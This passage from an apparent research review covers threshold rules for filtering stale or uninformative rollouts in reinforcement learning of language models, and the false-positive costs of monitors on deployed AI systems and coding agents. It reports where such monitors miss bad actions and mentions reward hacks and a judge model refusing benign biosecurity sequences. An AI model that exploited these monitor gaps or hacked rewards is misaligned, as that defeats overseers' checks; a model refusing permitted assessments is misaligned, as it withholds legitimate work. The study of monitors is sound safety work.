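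Duan repaired the probes by learning a map from the updated model's activations back to the original model's, using unlabelled text run through both models. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. Duan measured success by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, so the results don't show whether resetting the threshold would be enough when the scores have only shifted up or down. During reinforcement learning, the developer would also have to relearn the map as the policy changed.

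A small laboratory could compare threshold rules directly. Each of Wong and colleagues' runs took 8 to 12 GPU-hours, and their environments are public. Ten seeds for each of three threshold rules would take roughly 300 GPU-hours.

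## Experiments on rejecting stale or uninformative rollouts

Developers also reject rollouts for reasons unrelated to misbehaviour. A rollout may come from an outdated version of the policy, or it may provide no training signal because every attempt at the prompt earned the same reward. Detecting these problems takes no extra labelling, since developers can measure staleness by comparing the rollout's probability under the old and current policies, and success from the reward. Researchers have tried many threshold rules for rejecting such rollouts, including some that adapt to each batch.

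### How rollouts go stale

Generating rollouts is slow, so developers often split a large batch into several minibatches and update the policy after each one. By the last minibatch, the policy is several updates newer than the one that generated the rollouts. Asynchronous training leaves less hardware idle by having some machines generate rollouts while others update the policy, but the rollouts then arrive several versions late. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) reduced a tool-use run from 420 GPU-hours to 169 by letting rollouts lag up to two updates behind, with slightly higher accuracy.

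Even when a rollout is fresh, the copy of the model that generated it and the copy being trained can give the same token somewhat different probabilities, though both started from the same weights. This happens because the software that generates text often uses different numerical routines from the software that trains the model. Some developers also generate text in FP8, a fast 8-bit number format, while training in the more precise 16-bit format BF16. Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AIS*, generated rollouts 1.1 to 2.8 times faster this way.

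The importance ratio measures all of these mismatches. For the token $y_t$ at position $t$ of a response, it is

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_b(y_t \mid h_t)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy, $\pi_b$ is the policy that generated the token, and $h_t$ is all the text before it, including the prompt. If a token had a probability of 0.2 when the old policy wrote it and has 0.3 now, its ratio is 1.5. Weighting the token's contribution by 1.5 compensates for the old policy having chosen it too rarely.

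The exact ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios, which is too unstable for long responses. For 1,000 tokens, the product is about 21,000 if each ratio is 1.01 and about 0.00004 if each is 0.99. Most methods therefore limit the token ratios individually or average them.

Unlike a probe's score, a ratio has a natural reference point, because 1 always means the probability hasn't changed. A fixed cutoff on the ratio therefore keeps its meaning throughout training, although the share of rollouts beyond it can still change a lot.

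### Fixed limits on the ratio

The standard limit is clipping. GRPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

for each token, where $A$ is the advantage of the response and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. A token in a good response stops contributing once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token in a bad response stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. Clipping doesn't remove every extreme ratio. A token in a bad response with a ratio of 5 still contributes, with five times the usual weight.

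A token mask is stricter. It drops every token whose ratio is outside a band, such as 0.5 to 2, whatever the advantage. A sequence mask drops the whole response if a summary of its $T$ token ratios is too extreme:

| Summary | Formula | Drops the response if |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | $G = \exp\big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log\rho_t\big)$ | $G$ is outside $1/\tau$ to $\tau$ |
| Mean absolute change | $\exp\big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \lvert\log\rho_t\rvert\big)$ | it exceeds $\tau$ |
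| Largest change | $\max_t \frac{1}{2}(\log\rho_t)^2$ | it exceeds, for example, 0.05 |

The rule in the last row drops a response if any token has a ratio below 0.73 or above 1.37, so it is more likely to drop long responses. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a ratio outside this range, the rule drops 10% of responses with 1,000 tokens and 80% of those with 16,000. Averaging over tokens avoids this problem but can hide large changes in individual tokens.

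### Changes that cancel out

Suppose a response has two tokens, with probability ratios of 10 and 0.1. Both probabilities have changed tenfold, but the geometric mean of the ratios is 1, the same as for a response whose probabilities haven't changed. No threshold on the geometric mean can separate these two responses. *CARM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue for the mean absolute change, which gives the pair a score of 10. Increases and decreases also cancel out in practice. In one real response of 8,619 tokens, the average absolute log-ratio was nearly ten times the size of the average log-ratio.

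The CARM threshold also limits how many tokens can have changed a lot. A token with a ratio below 0.8 or above 1.28 has an absolute log-ratio of at least 0.223. With $\tau = 1.02$, the average absolute log-ratio in an accepted response can't exceed $\log 1.02$, or 0.0198, so at most 0.0198/0.223, or 8.9%, of its tokens can be outside that range.

The CARM experiments trained two Qwen3.5 models on mathematics, with several fixed thresholds for each mask. The table gives average accuracy on three years of problems from AIME, a US school competition. Within each mask, only the threshold varies.

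| Mask | Threshold $\tau$ | 4B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.8% | 70.4% |
| Geometric mean | 1.0025 | 69.0% | 71.7% |
| | 1.005 | 69.2% | 74.0% |
| | 1.01 | 66.7% | 69.7% |
| | 1.02 | 52.6% | 71.7% |
| | 1.03 | 52.4% | 69.9% |
| CARM | 1.02 | 70.4% | 73.0% |
| | 1.025 | 69.2% | 77.5% |
| | 1.03 | 68.0% | 73.8% |
| | 1.04 | 66.8% | 74.2% |

At the best threshold for each mask, CARM was ahead by 1.3 points on the smaller model and 3.5 on the larger. Moving the geometric-mean threshold from 1.005 to 1.02 lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 16.6 points, so a poorly chosen threshold did far more harm than cancellation. On the larger model, accuracy rises and falls between neighbouring thresholds, which suggests noise accounts for several points. Zhang and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint by its AIME accuracy, which inflates all of these figures.

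At their best thresholds, both masks dropped between 52% and 56% of responses on average. For each model, the two masks' shares differed by no more than about one percentage point, so CARM's advantage doesn't come from dropping a different amount of data. Dropping more than half the responses evidently did less harm than training on stale ones.

The same study tested a token mask with a band of 0.5 to 5. With both models, the mask did worse on mathematics than no mask. On coding problems, it raised average accuracy from 58.4% to 65.4%, about the same as with the geometric mean. The study tested only one setting of the mask, so the result is weak evidence about token masks in general.

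Another ablation kept CARM's score and threshold but applied the mask only to responses with negative advantages, as DeepSeek-V3.2 does with its own mask. AIME accuracy fell from 75.6% to 60.3%, so both stale successes and stale failures seem to harm training.

### A fixed threshold that rarely triggers

A ratio treats rare and common tokens alike. A token that goes from 1% to 1.2% has the same ratio as one that goes from 50% to 60%, although the second change moves fifty times as much probability. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, therefore use a different score. If a token had probability $p$ when the old policy generated it and has probability $q$ now, its score is

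$$d_t = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, applied to the choice between this token and any other. The rare token in the example scores 0.00018 and the common one 0.020, more than a hundred times as much. The method averages the scores over a response and drops the response if the average exceeds a fixed admission threshold $\delta$.

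Hu and colleagues previously tried a geometric-mean mask with bounds of 0.999 and 1.001. It rejected up to 99% of the data, and training collapsed. *Stable Asynchrony* describes a more extreme case, in which rollouts lagged 12 updates behind and a geometric-mean mask removed every sequence. A batch-quantile rule always keeps most of the batch, so it can't fail this way, but everything it keeps might be stale.

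Results were much less sensitive to the exact value of the new threshold. Two runs on a small mathematics model, differing only in their thresholds of 0.001 and 0.003, reached average accuracies of 37.1% and 37.6% after 4,000 updates. The gap was never much above one point at the checkpoints tested. The looser setting rejected 0.13% of responses, or about one every six updates with 128 responses per update. A 5% batch-quantile rule would have dropped six or seven in every update.

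Even rare rejections may matter in a long run. With another small model, whose rollouts lagged about four updates behind, the researchers trained with and without the gate at $\delta = 0.005$:

| Update, approximately | With gate | Without gate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| 5,000 | 32.2% | 30.6% |
| 5,900 | 33.7% | 30.6% |

The gated run led in all seven evaluations after update 5,000. Each setting had one run, so chance could explain part of the gap. A test that stopped at 4,000 updates would have shown no difference.

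Hu and colleagues also applied a threshold of 0.001 to individual tokens instead of whole responses. Training remained stable for 2,160 updates with the response-level gate but collapsed by update 1,237 with the token-level gate. They argue that dropping a stale token doesn't undo its influence, because the later tokens still depend on it. However, the same threshold is stricter for single tokens, since a response can average below 0.001 and still contain many tokens above it. The collapse may therefore be partly due to a token-level cutoff that was too tight.

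### Caps that depend on the batch

Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, adapt a method called P3O, which limits ratios by how unevenly they are distributed in the current batch. It measures this with the effective sample size. Suppose that $n$ contributions to an update are independent, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and that their weights are the ratios $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_n$. The variance of the weighted average is

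$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i \rho_i^2}{\big(\sum_i \rho_i\big)^2}.$$

A plain average of $m$ contributions has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of equally weighted contributions that would be just as informative. Dividing that number by $n$ gives the normalized effective sample size:

$$e = \frac{\big(\sum_i \rho_i\big)^2}{n\sum_i \rho_i^2}.$$

The normalized effective sample size $e$ of $n$ importance ratios is 1 when all the ratios are equal and approaches $1/n$ when one ratio dominates. P3O gives each token the weight $\min(\rho_t, e)$, so the cap falls as the ratios spread out. It also adds a penalty of strength $1-e$ for moving away from the policy that generated the data.

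For ratios of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, the sum is 4 and the sum of squares is 7, so $e = 16/(4 \times 7)$, or 0.57. The table compares this value with those for other sets of four ratios.

| Ratios | Effective sample size $e$ | Weights after the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.99, 0.99 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2.5 | 0.57 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.57 |
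| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

In the third batch, the cap reduces the last token from five times the weight of the others to 1.14 times. No weight is ever zero, so P3O reweights tokens without dropping any. Like a batch quantile, however, it makes each token's weight depend on the rest of the batch. A token with a ratio of 1 has full weight in the first batch but would have a weight of about 0.57 if the other tokens were like those in the third. The last row shows a weakness of the measure, which detects only uneven changes. A uniform shift is unlikely in a large batch, though, because the ratios should average about 1.

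The difference from GRPO was clearest when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base in BF16 with FP8 rollouts. GRPO used a fixed clip of $\epsilon = 0.4$.

| Benchmark and method | Untrained | Step 15 | Step 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, GRPO | 7.7% | 15.4% | 0.2% |
| AIME 2024, P3O | 7.7% | 15.8% | 17.3% |
| AMC, GRPO | 22.8% | 49.9% | 2.9% |
| AMC, P3O | 22.8% | 47.8% | 52.9% |

P3O and GRPO reached nearly the same peak reward at step 16, so P3O prevented a collapse but didn't learn faster. With a smaller model, neither method collapsed. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold rule, because P3O also adds the penalty and keeps the gradient of tokens that GRPO would clip. GRPO had no separate correction for the FP8 mismatch, and each method had only one run.

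The two methods were more alike in an asynchronous experiment. GRPO's clip had no effect, and its only active limit was a fixed cap of 5 on the ratio. P3O differed only in its adaptive cap and the penalty. GRPO was ahead in the middle of the run, but P3O led at 22 of the last 23 steps and finished with a reward of 0.607, compared with 0.510 for GRPO. A cap of 5 is loose, so a tighter fixed cap might have narrowed the gap.

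Fakoor and colleagues also varied GRPO's clip. On a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the final training rewards were 0.196, 0.467 and 0.514 with $\epsilon$ at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. P3O reached 0.510 without a clip setting. The best fixed clip did as well as P3O's adaptive cap, so the main benefit of adapting was not having to tune the clip. Training reward was a poor guide to test performance here, since every trained model scored below the untrained one when the test allowed long answers.

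AIS, the method of Zhou and colleagues, adapts how strongly the ratio affects the update. Its weight is

$$1 + \alpha\big(\min(\rho_t, C) - 1\big),$$

where $C$ is a fixed cap and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. With a ratio of 3 and a cap of 5, the weight is 3 when $\alpha = 1$ and 1.5 when $\alpha = 0.25$. The method raises $\alpha$ when the two copies of the model disagree more, and lowers it when a few large ratios dominate the batch. An earlier method, truncated importance sampling, uses the same kind of cap but always has $\alpha = 1$.

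| Training | AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 rollouts | 36.7% | 69.5% |
| FP8, no correction ($\alpha = 0$) | 26.8% | 60.0% |
| FP8, truncated ratios ($\alpha = 1$) | 34.2% | 66.7% |
| FP8, AIS (adaptive $\alpha$) | 43.3% | 73.3% |

This comes closer to isolating the effect of adapting, because the basic correction stays the same. Still, a constant $\alpha$ of 0.5 might produce some of the gain, and AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The adaptive rule also has several fixed constants, including $C$ and the level of disagreement at which the correction reaches full strength.

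Effective sample size can also serve as a warning. In *Stable Asynchrony*, it collapsed shortly before the policy did when rollouts lagged ten updates behind. Huang and colleagues therefore lower the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the effective sample size, relative to its value with fresh rollouts. If it falls to a quarter of that value, the learning rate halves. With this rule, training remained stable even when rollouts lagged 128 updates behind, but the method also changes how advantages are calculated, so the stability can't be attributed to the learning-rate rule alone. The method keeps a fixed cap of 8 on the ratio for a whole response.

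### When every ratio is 1

If the policy makes one update per batch and the two copies of the model agree, every ratio is exactly 1. Clipping and ratio masks then do nothing. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, found that GRPO eventually collapsed in this setting on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Their method, Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO), instead drops responses that the current policy already finds very likely. It calculates the average log-probability per token,

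$$\bar\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t),$$

and drops the response if $\bar\ell > -0.15$, which corresponds to a typical token probability above 0.86.

The reason for the gate is that changing the probability of a near-certain token disturbs the policy more. Changing a token's probability from $p$ by a small amount $\Delta$ moves the whole distribution by a KL divergence of at least about

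$$\frac{\Delta^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

For the same $\Delta$, this is 25 times as large at $p = 0.99$ as at $p = 0.5$.

In a sweep of the cutoff on Countdown, looser cutoffs (closer to zero) let through more of the very likely responses, and training collapsed early. Tighter cutoffs dropped too many responses, so the reward levelled off at a lower value before training became unstable. The same cutoff of −0.15 worked for two models and two tasks, but neither model had more than three billion parameters.

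The LGPO paper recommends setting the cutoff near the top 10–20% of sampled responses and then keeping it fixed, so it is a relative threshold when chosen and an absolute one during training, like the thresholds for jailbreak detectors. On Countdown, the gate removed 24.7% of all training tokens, so the flagged share can exceed the range used to set the cutoff. A batch-quantile rule would hold the share at, say, 15%, but if the policy became more confident, the rule's cutoff would rise towards zero, into the range where fixed cutoffs led to collapse. The LGPO experiments don't test this, but they suggest that the level of the cutoff matters more than the share of responses it removes, because training collapsed within 100 steps when random responses were dropped at the same rate as LGPO.

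Other ablations also favoured a strict limit. Applying the gate only some of the time, at random, led to collapse, and lower probabilities of applying it led to earlier collapse. Gating only the very likely responses with positive advantages didn't prevent collapse either. The full gate discarded little from successful responses, since only 6% of the tokens it removed had positive advantages, while 45% had negative advantages and 49% had an advantage of zero.

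### Dropping groups with identical rewards

When every rollout in a group earns the same reward, all of the group's advantages are zero. Dropping the group loses no learning signal from the reward, so zero spread in rewards is an obvious fixed threshold. Dropping such groups can still change the update. If the optimizer averages over the whole batch and only a quarter of the groups have any spread, keeping the others shrinks the average gradient to a quarter of what it would be without them.

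For a prompt with success probability $p$, a group of $G$ independent rollouts has identical rewards with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$.

| Success probability | Identical rewards, 8 rollouts | Identical rewards, 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 20% or 80% | 17% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |

The flagged share therefore changes during training, even under a fixed threshold. On a hard set of problems, the share starts high, falls as the policy begins to succeed, and rises again when the policy has mastered most of them.

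DAPO, a popular method, replaces uninformative groups of rollouts by generating new ones until the batch is full. Fakoor and colleagues ran a version that drops these groups without replacing them, so the batch shrinks. When few groups remain, the smaller batch makes the update noisier, but refilling it takes more compute to generate text.

### Success-rate bands and the cost of refilling

Some filters also drop groups whose rewards vary only slightly. ReNCE, a method for training models to reason, excludes prompts that are too easy or too hard, using a fixed band of success rates. Hu and colleagues applied such a band once, before training, to build one of their datasets, which contains 1,460 mathematics problems that the initial model solved 20–80% of the time. Training then ran for 6,000 updates of 128 rollouts each, an average of more than 500 rollouts per problem, so many problems had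 probably left the band long before the end.

A band that the developer checks at every step follows the policy, but it can empty. Suppose there are 300 easy, 400 medium and 300 hard prompts. The filter generates eight rollouts for each and keeps the prompts with two to six successes. The success rates in this invented example rise as the policy improves:

| Stage | Success rates: easy, medium, hard | Prompts kept | Largest group among those kept | Prompts to try for 100 kept |
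|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50%, 5%, 0% | 302 | easy, 92% | 331 |
| Middle | 90%, 50%, 5% | 445 | medium, 84% | 225 |
| Late | 99%, 95%, 20% | 173 | hard, 86% | 579 |
| End | 99%, 99%, 90% | 58 | hard, 97% | 1,724 |

The number of prompts in the band rises as the medium ones become solvable, then falls as the policy masters them. Refilling the batch keeps it at 100 prompts, but these are almost all easy at the start and almost all hard by the end. A policy trained only on hard prompts could get worse at easy ones, and the filter would readmit those only after their success rates had fallen.

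Refilling also makes each step take longer. Zhou and colleagues say that generation can take up to 70% of the time in a training run. At that share, a step in the last row would take about 12 times as long as a step that trained on the first 100 prompts.

Measured success rates are noisy too. A prompt with a true success rate of 20% stays in this band only half the time. The band also drops every group with exactly one success in eight, even though that success might be the first correct solution to a hard problem or the first reward hack. Its advantage would have been 2.65, the largest a success can have in a group of eight.

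### Relative filters on reward spread and rank

A developer can avoid an empty batch by using a relative rule, such as keeping a fixed number of groups with the largest reward spread in each batch, which also removes the need to refill. Towards the end of training, such a rule keeps groups with seven successes in eight rollouts and, if there aren't enough of those, groups with no spread.

A filter can also compare each group's spread with a percentile of past spreads, for example by dropping groups below the 30th percentile of the last few thousand. The threshold then falls as the policy masters its prompts, but it lags when the prompts change suddenly. Ties are a problem for both rules when rewards are either 0 or 1, because the standard deviation in a group of eight can then take only five values: 0, 0.33, 0.43, 0.48 and 0.5. If more than 30% of past groups had zero spread, the 30th percentile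 is zero, and a rule that drops groups strictly below it drops nothing.

PF-PPO ranks rollouts instead of groups and is meant for tasks where a reward model provides the reward. It assumes that the reward model is more reliable on very good and very bad answers than on those in between. It generates several answers to each prompt, ranks them by predicted reward and trains on a selection, such as the best and the worst. Because the filter uses ranks, it keeps working if the reward model's scores drift upwards for all answers to a prompt.

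A rank doesn't measure the size of a difference, though. If eight answers to a prompt score between 0.71 and 0.74, they may be equally good, but the filter still selects a best and a worst. GRPO would then give those two answers advantages of +1 and −1, exactly as if they had scored 1 and 0. Requiring a minimum absolute gap between their scores would prevent this, but that minimum is another number to choose.

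## False positives in real training runs and deployed monitors

A false positive in a training run wastes the compute that produced the item and leaves a smaller batch. If the monitor flags one kind of good item more often than others, it also biases the data. The trained model may lose capability as a result. If people check the flags, each false positive takes up their time. Training logs and operating records give figures for some of these effects, mostly for fixed thresholds.

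### Gradient limits in two sets of logs

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) published unusually complete records of pretraining a 1.6-billion-parameter language model on 400 billion tokens. Training took 80,957 steps on 48 H100 GPUs and used two fixed limits on the gradient norm. The optimizer clipped the gradient when its norm was above 1 and skipped five steps where the norm was above 5.

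The lower limit acted on 343 steps over the whole run, or 0.42%, but on only 0.16% of steps after the first 1,300, so most of the clipping happened during warmup. The higher limit fired twice, at norms of 5.78 and 6.88, and the run lost ten steps. A norm of 7.06 at step 247 didn't trigger the higher limit, so it was presumably inactive that early.

The ten skipped steps took about 28 seconds each, or 3.7 GPU-hours in total out of roughly 32,000. Only two batches set off the rule, so eight or more of the skipped steps may have been on ordinary data, but they used so little compute that it hardly matters. A relative rule that skipped the 5% of steps with the largest norms would have discarded about 4,000 steps, 20 billion tokens and 1,600 GPU-hours. Its cutoff would have been a norm of 0.24, less than twice the median.

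The run finished without diverging, but this doesn't show that the limits prevented a divergence, because there was no second run without them. Donaghy and colleagues made every step reproducible bit for bit and released a checkpoint every 100 steps, so someone could restart shortly before the second large norm with the skip rule turned off. Running 1,000 steps would take only about 370 GPU-hours.

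By contrast, Kirouane (2026), in *Does the Mixer Matter?*, trained 32 small Greek–English models whose gradient norms exceeded the same limit of 1 on between 98.7% and 99.99% of steps after warmup. The median norm was around 3, compared with 0.13 for OPEN-1B. Batch size probably explains much of the gap. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, and Kirouane used 8,192 tokens per update, while OPEN-1B used 4.7 million for most of its run.

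All 32 runs finished normally. Kirouane notes that the optimizer, AdamW, rescales updates anyway, so shrinking every gradient by a similar factor may change little. Constant clipping is therefore not limited to relative rules such as CAST's.

### How many rollouts survive a filter

Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, measured how many rollouts remain after dropping groups with identical rewards. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics, with 256 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, and averaged the results over the first 200 steps.

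| Model size | Rollouts kept, of 2,048 | Groups all wrong | Groups all correct | Rollouts generated per rollout kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 692 (34%) | 61.5% | 4.8% | 3.0 |
| 1.7B | 902 (44%) | 47.4% | 8.6% | 2.3 |
| 4B | 999 (49%) | 30.1% | 21.1% | 2.0 |

These groups aren't false positives, since they would have given no learning signal from the reward, but they show that a filter can waste a lot of generation even when every group it drops is correctly dropped. On the largest model, everything except the weight update took 154 of the 194 seconds in an average step, on eight H100s. If the dropped rollouts used a proportional share of that time, they took about 35 GPU-hours over 200 steps, out of 112 for the whole run. The real figure may be higher, because wrong answers were several times as long as correct ones when Yoo and colleagues tested the trained models.

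The records for the 4B model also show why the flagged share alone is a poor summary of what the filter removes. Before training, 49.5% of the model's groups were all wrong (the prompts were too hard) and almost none were all correct (too easy), so the filter would have dropped 49.5%. Over the next 200 steps it dropped a similar share, 51.2% on average, but about two fifths of those groups were all correct.

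### The bill for one run

This worked example is based on the same run, which generated about 409,600 rollouts over 200 steps. Suppose 0.1% of them, or about 410, are reward hacks, and a reviewer needs five minutes to check each flag. The fixed threshold starts with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In the second row, the false-positive rate has risen to 15%, about the size of the worst jump that Shire and Kim measured after a model update. The last two rows assume a perfect ranking.

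| Rule | Good rollouts dropped | Hacks caught | GPU-hours wasted | Hours to review every flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 4,100 | 328 | 1.1 | 370 |
| Fixed threshold after upward drift | 61,400 | 328 or more | 17 | 5,100 |
| Batch quantile, top 5% | 20,000 | 410 | 5.5 | 1,700 |
| Tracked threshold, 5% target | 20,100 | 410 | 5.5 | 1,700 |

The batch-quantile and tracked rules flag almost the same number of rollouts. The earlier bound keeps the tracked rule's total within 21 flags of its target when scores lie between 0 and 1 and the threshold updates after every rollout with a step size of 0.05. The fixed threshold flags the fewest rollouts while its false-positive rate stays near 1%, but the most after the drift. It starts to flag more than the 5% rules once its false-positive rate reaches about 5%.

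Review is by far the largest cost for a run this small. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour and $50 per hour of review, the batch quantile wastes about $16 of compute and $85,000 of staff time. In practice, nobody would review every flag. Reading a random sample of 400 flags takes 33 hours and, for the fixed threshold before drift, would estimate the share of correct flags (about 7%) to within about three percentage points. Sampling flags for review doesn't reduce the wasted compute. In a run of a million GPU-hours, dropping 5% of the rollouts wastes nearly 50,000 GPU-hours.

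If rollouts contribute independently to the update, dropping 5% of them at random shrinks the batch and increases the noise in the average by 2.6%, and dropping 15% increases it by 8.5%. Losing a random 5% of the good rollouts should therefore do little harm to learning. The harm is likely to be greater if the monitor keeps dropping the same kind of rollout.

### Flags on live traffic

Monitors on deployed models flag a far smaller share than the 5% in the example. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores every exchange. If the score is above a fixed threshold, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system decides whether to refuse based on a weighted combination of the two scores.

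In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system as a shadow deployment on production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring exchanges without affecting users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. The deployment results don't include the volume of traffic or the share of flags that were correct. Still, the system can't have wrongly flagged more than 0.05% of exchanges. The drop from 0.38% is harder to interpret, because the traffic and the underlying model had changed along with the classifier.

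The probe flags about the same share of traffic as a 5% relative rule would, which is acceptable because a flag at that stage only leads to a second check. The new system used 3.5% as much compute as the previous generation, which ran full classifiers on all traffic.

For a service with a million exchanges a day, the yearly bill would be:

| Rule | Exchanges flagged per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
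| Fixed threshold that flags 0.05% | 500 | 183,000 |
| Fixed threshold that flags 0.38% | 3,800 | 1.4 million |
| Batch quantile or tracked threshold, 5% | 50,000 | 18 million |

If one exchange in 100,000 is dangerous, a million exchanges a day include ten dangerous ones. Even if the first rule catches all ten, 98% of its flags are on harmless exchanges. The relative rules could also use a target of 0.05%, but they would then still flag only 500 exchanges a day during an attack.

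Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two earlier versions of their monitor to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Both versions flagged less than that on production traffic, at 0.073% and 0.038%.

The false-positive rate of a monitor for coding agents varied much more. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an automatic mode in which a classifier blocks risky actions, so the user doesn't have to approve each action. According to gu-log (2026), Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions and measured a false-positive rate of 8.5% for the first stage and 0.4% for the full pipeline. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test of clean-up jobs and service restarts, with varying instructions and levels of risk. In that test, the classifier blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions (19.8%) and missed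 81% of the unacceptable ones. The test was small, and another Claude model did most of the labelling. Even so, the roughly fifty-fold difference from the full pipeline's 0.4% suggests that a false-positive rate depends on the traffic as well as the monitor, so a developer can't assume that a rate measured in one setting will hold in another.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a safeguard against repeated false positives. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. If every action is acceptable and errors are independent, twenty blocks take about 5,000 actions at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, and about 100 at a rate of 19.8%. The agent therefore rarely reaches the limit on ordinary work, but reaches it fairly quickly when the classifier doesn't suit the task. A training filter could have a similar limit that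 pauses the run after too many flags.

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents sends alerts to human reviewers. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in five months the monitor covered tens of millions of agent trajectories and produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately testing it. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 trajectories. At half an hour each, the alerts would take 500 hours to review. A rule that flagged the top 5% of trajectories would have produced at least half a million alerts, enough to occupy about 300 full-time reviewers for the same five months.

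OpenAI also said that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure recall, because it leaves out misbehaviour that nobody noticed. Misbehaviour is so rare here that estimating recall by auditing unflagged trajectories would need a very large random sample.

Drift detectors add to reviewers' workload because somebody has to investigate each false alarm before deciding whether to move a threshold. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, 45 of 800 control streams without drift triggered an alarm. The false alarm rate was 2.0% for one classifier and 9.5% for another.

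### Good items that resemble bad ones

An average false-positive rate can be low while one group of users or one type of data bears most of the errors. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe they selected had these false-positive rates on test data:

| Harmless prompts | False-positive rate |
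|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% |
| Very long coding prompts | 1.2% |
| Security questions | 6.7% |
| Longer conversations about security | 11.5% |

Kramár and colleagues accepted this imbalance when they set the threshold. They minimized a weighted average of error rates on validation data, with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on harmless security prompts. One percentage point of false positives on ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as 10 points of missed attacks or 25 points of false positives on harmless security prompts. They reasoned that attacks are very rare and that occasionally flagging a harmless security prompt is acceptable.

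That may be reasonable for a chatbot, where a user can rephrase the question. If a developer filtered training data at the same rates, the filter would remove harmless security material about 10 to 16 times as often as ordinary code. The resulting model would be trained on less material about defending computers. The overall false-positive rate would hardly reflect this. If 1% of prompts were harmless security questions and the rest were ordinary code, the overall rate would be about 0.8%.

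Language-model judges can add to false positives by declining to answer. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of biosecurity screening, asked Claude models to assess biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37.6% of the benign sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. These refusals don't come from a score threshold, but a filter still needs a rule for handling them. If it treats every refusal as a flag, Sonnet's false-positive rate is at least 37.6%. Excluding refusals from the calculation, as one of the study's two scoring methods does, removes these errors from the statistics but leaves the sequences unassessed.

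In reinforcement learning, correct answers to hard problems may be the items most at risk of being wrongly rejected. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors by reward verifiers. One language-model verifier, which had no reference answers to compare with, wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Because models solve hard problems less often, the pooled false-positive rate can still be low. If 90% of the correct answers are to easy problems and 10% to hard ones, it is 5.4%.

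A batch quantile doesn't fix this kind of bias. If correct answers to hard problems get the highest scores, the quantile rule removes them first in every batch.

### Random errors and errors a policy can trigger

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower the final accuracy when training is short. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger can stop its progress or make it collapse. A verifier's "false positive" is a wrong answer that it accepts, which corresponds to a monitor's false negative, a bad rollout that the monitor misses.

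For random errors, a simple quantity predicts the effect:

$$J = 1 - \Pr(\text{reward} \mid \text{bad}) - \Pr(\text{no reward} \mid \text{good}).$$

If the errors don't depend on anything else about the rollout, they scale the average learning signal by $J$. Learning is slower when $J$ is positive, stops when $J$ is zero and goes in the wrong direction when $J$ is negative. For a monitor that cancels the reward of every rollout it flags, $J$ equals recall minus the false-positive rate. In Wong and colleagues' calculation, the same difference determined whether a penalty made hacking unprofitable.

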